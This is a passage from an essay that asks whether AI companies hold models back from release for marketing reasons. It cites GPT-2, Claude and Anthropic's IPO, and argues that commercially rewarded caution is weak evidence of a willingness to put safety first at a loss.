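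If a company held a model back for publicity, we would expect it to announce the decision. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview, so marketing may have played a part in both decisions. Marketing is a poor explanation for holding back Claude in 2022 or GPT-6.1 Astra, because neither company volunteered the news at the time. Anthropic has since made good use of the Claude story, but that doesn't mean it held the model back for that purpose.

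A reputation for caution also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public mission. Not everyone still believes that Anthropic is cautious, either. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that a business can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision.

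That reply shows why Anthropic can't simply deny that caution is good marketing. The race to the top depends on safety bringing in business. But as safety brings in more business, a careful decision becomes weaker evidence that Anthropic would put safety first at a loss. Amodei can say without contradiction that holding a model back was expensive at first and paid off later. CSET would call this a reducible cost, and a patient company that cared only about profit would pay it too.
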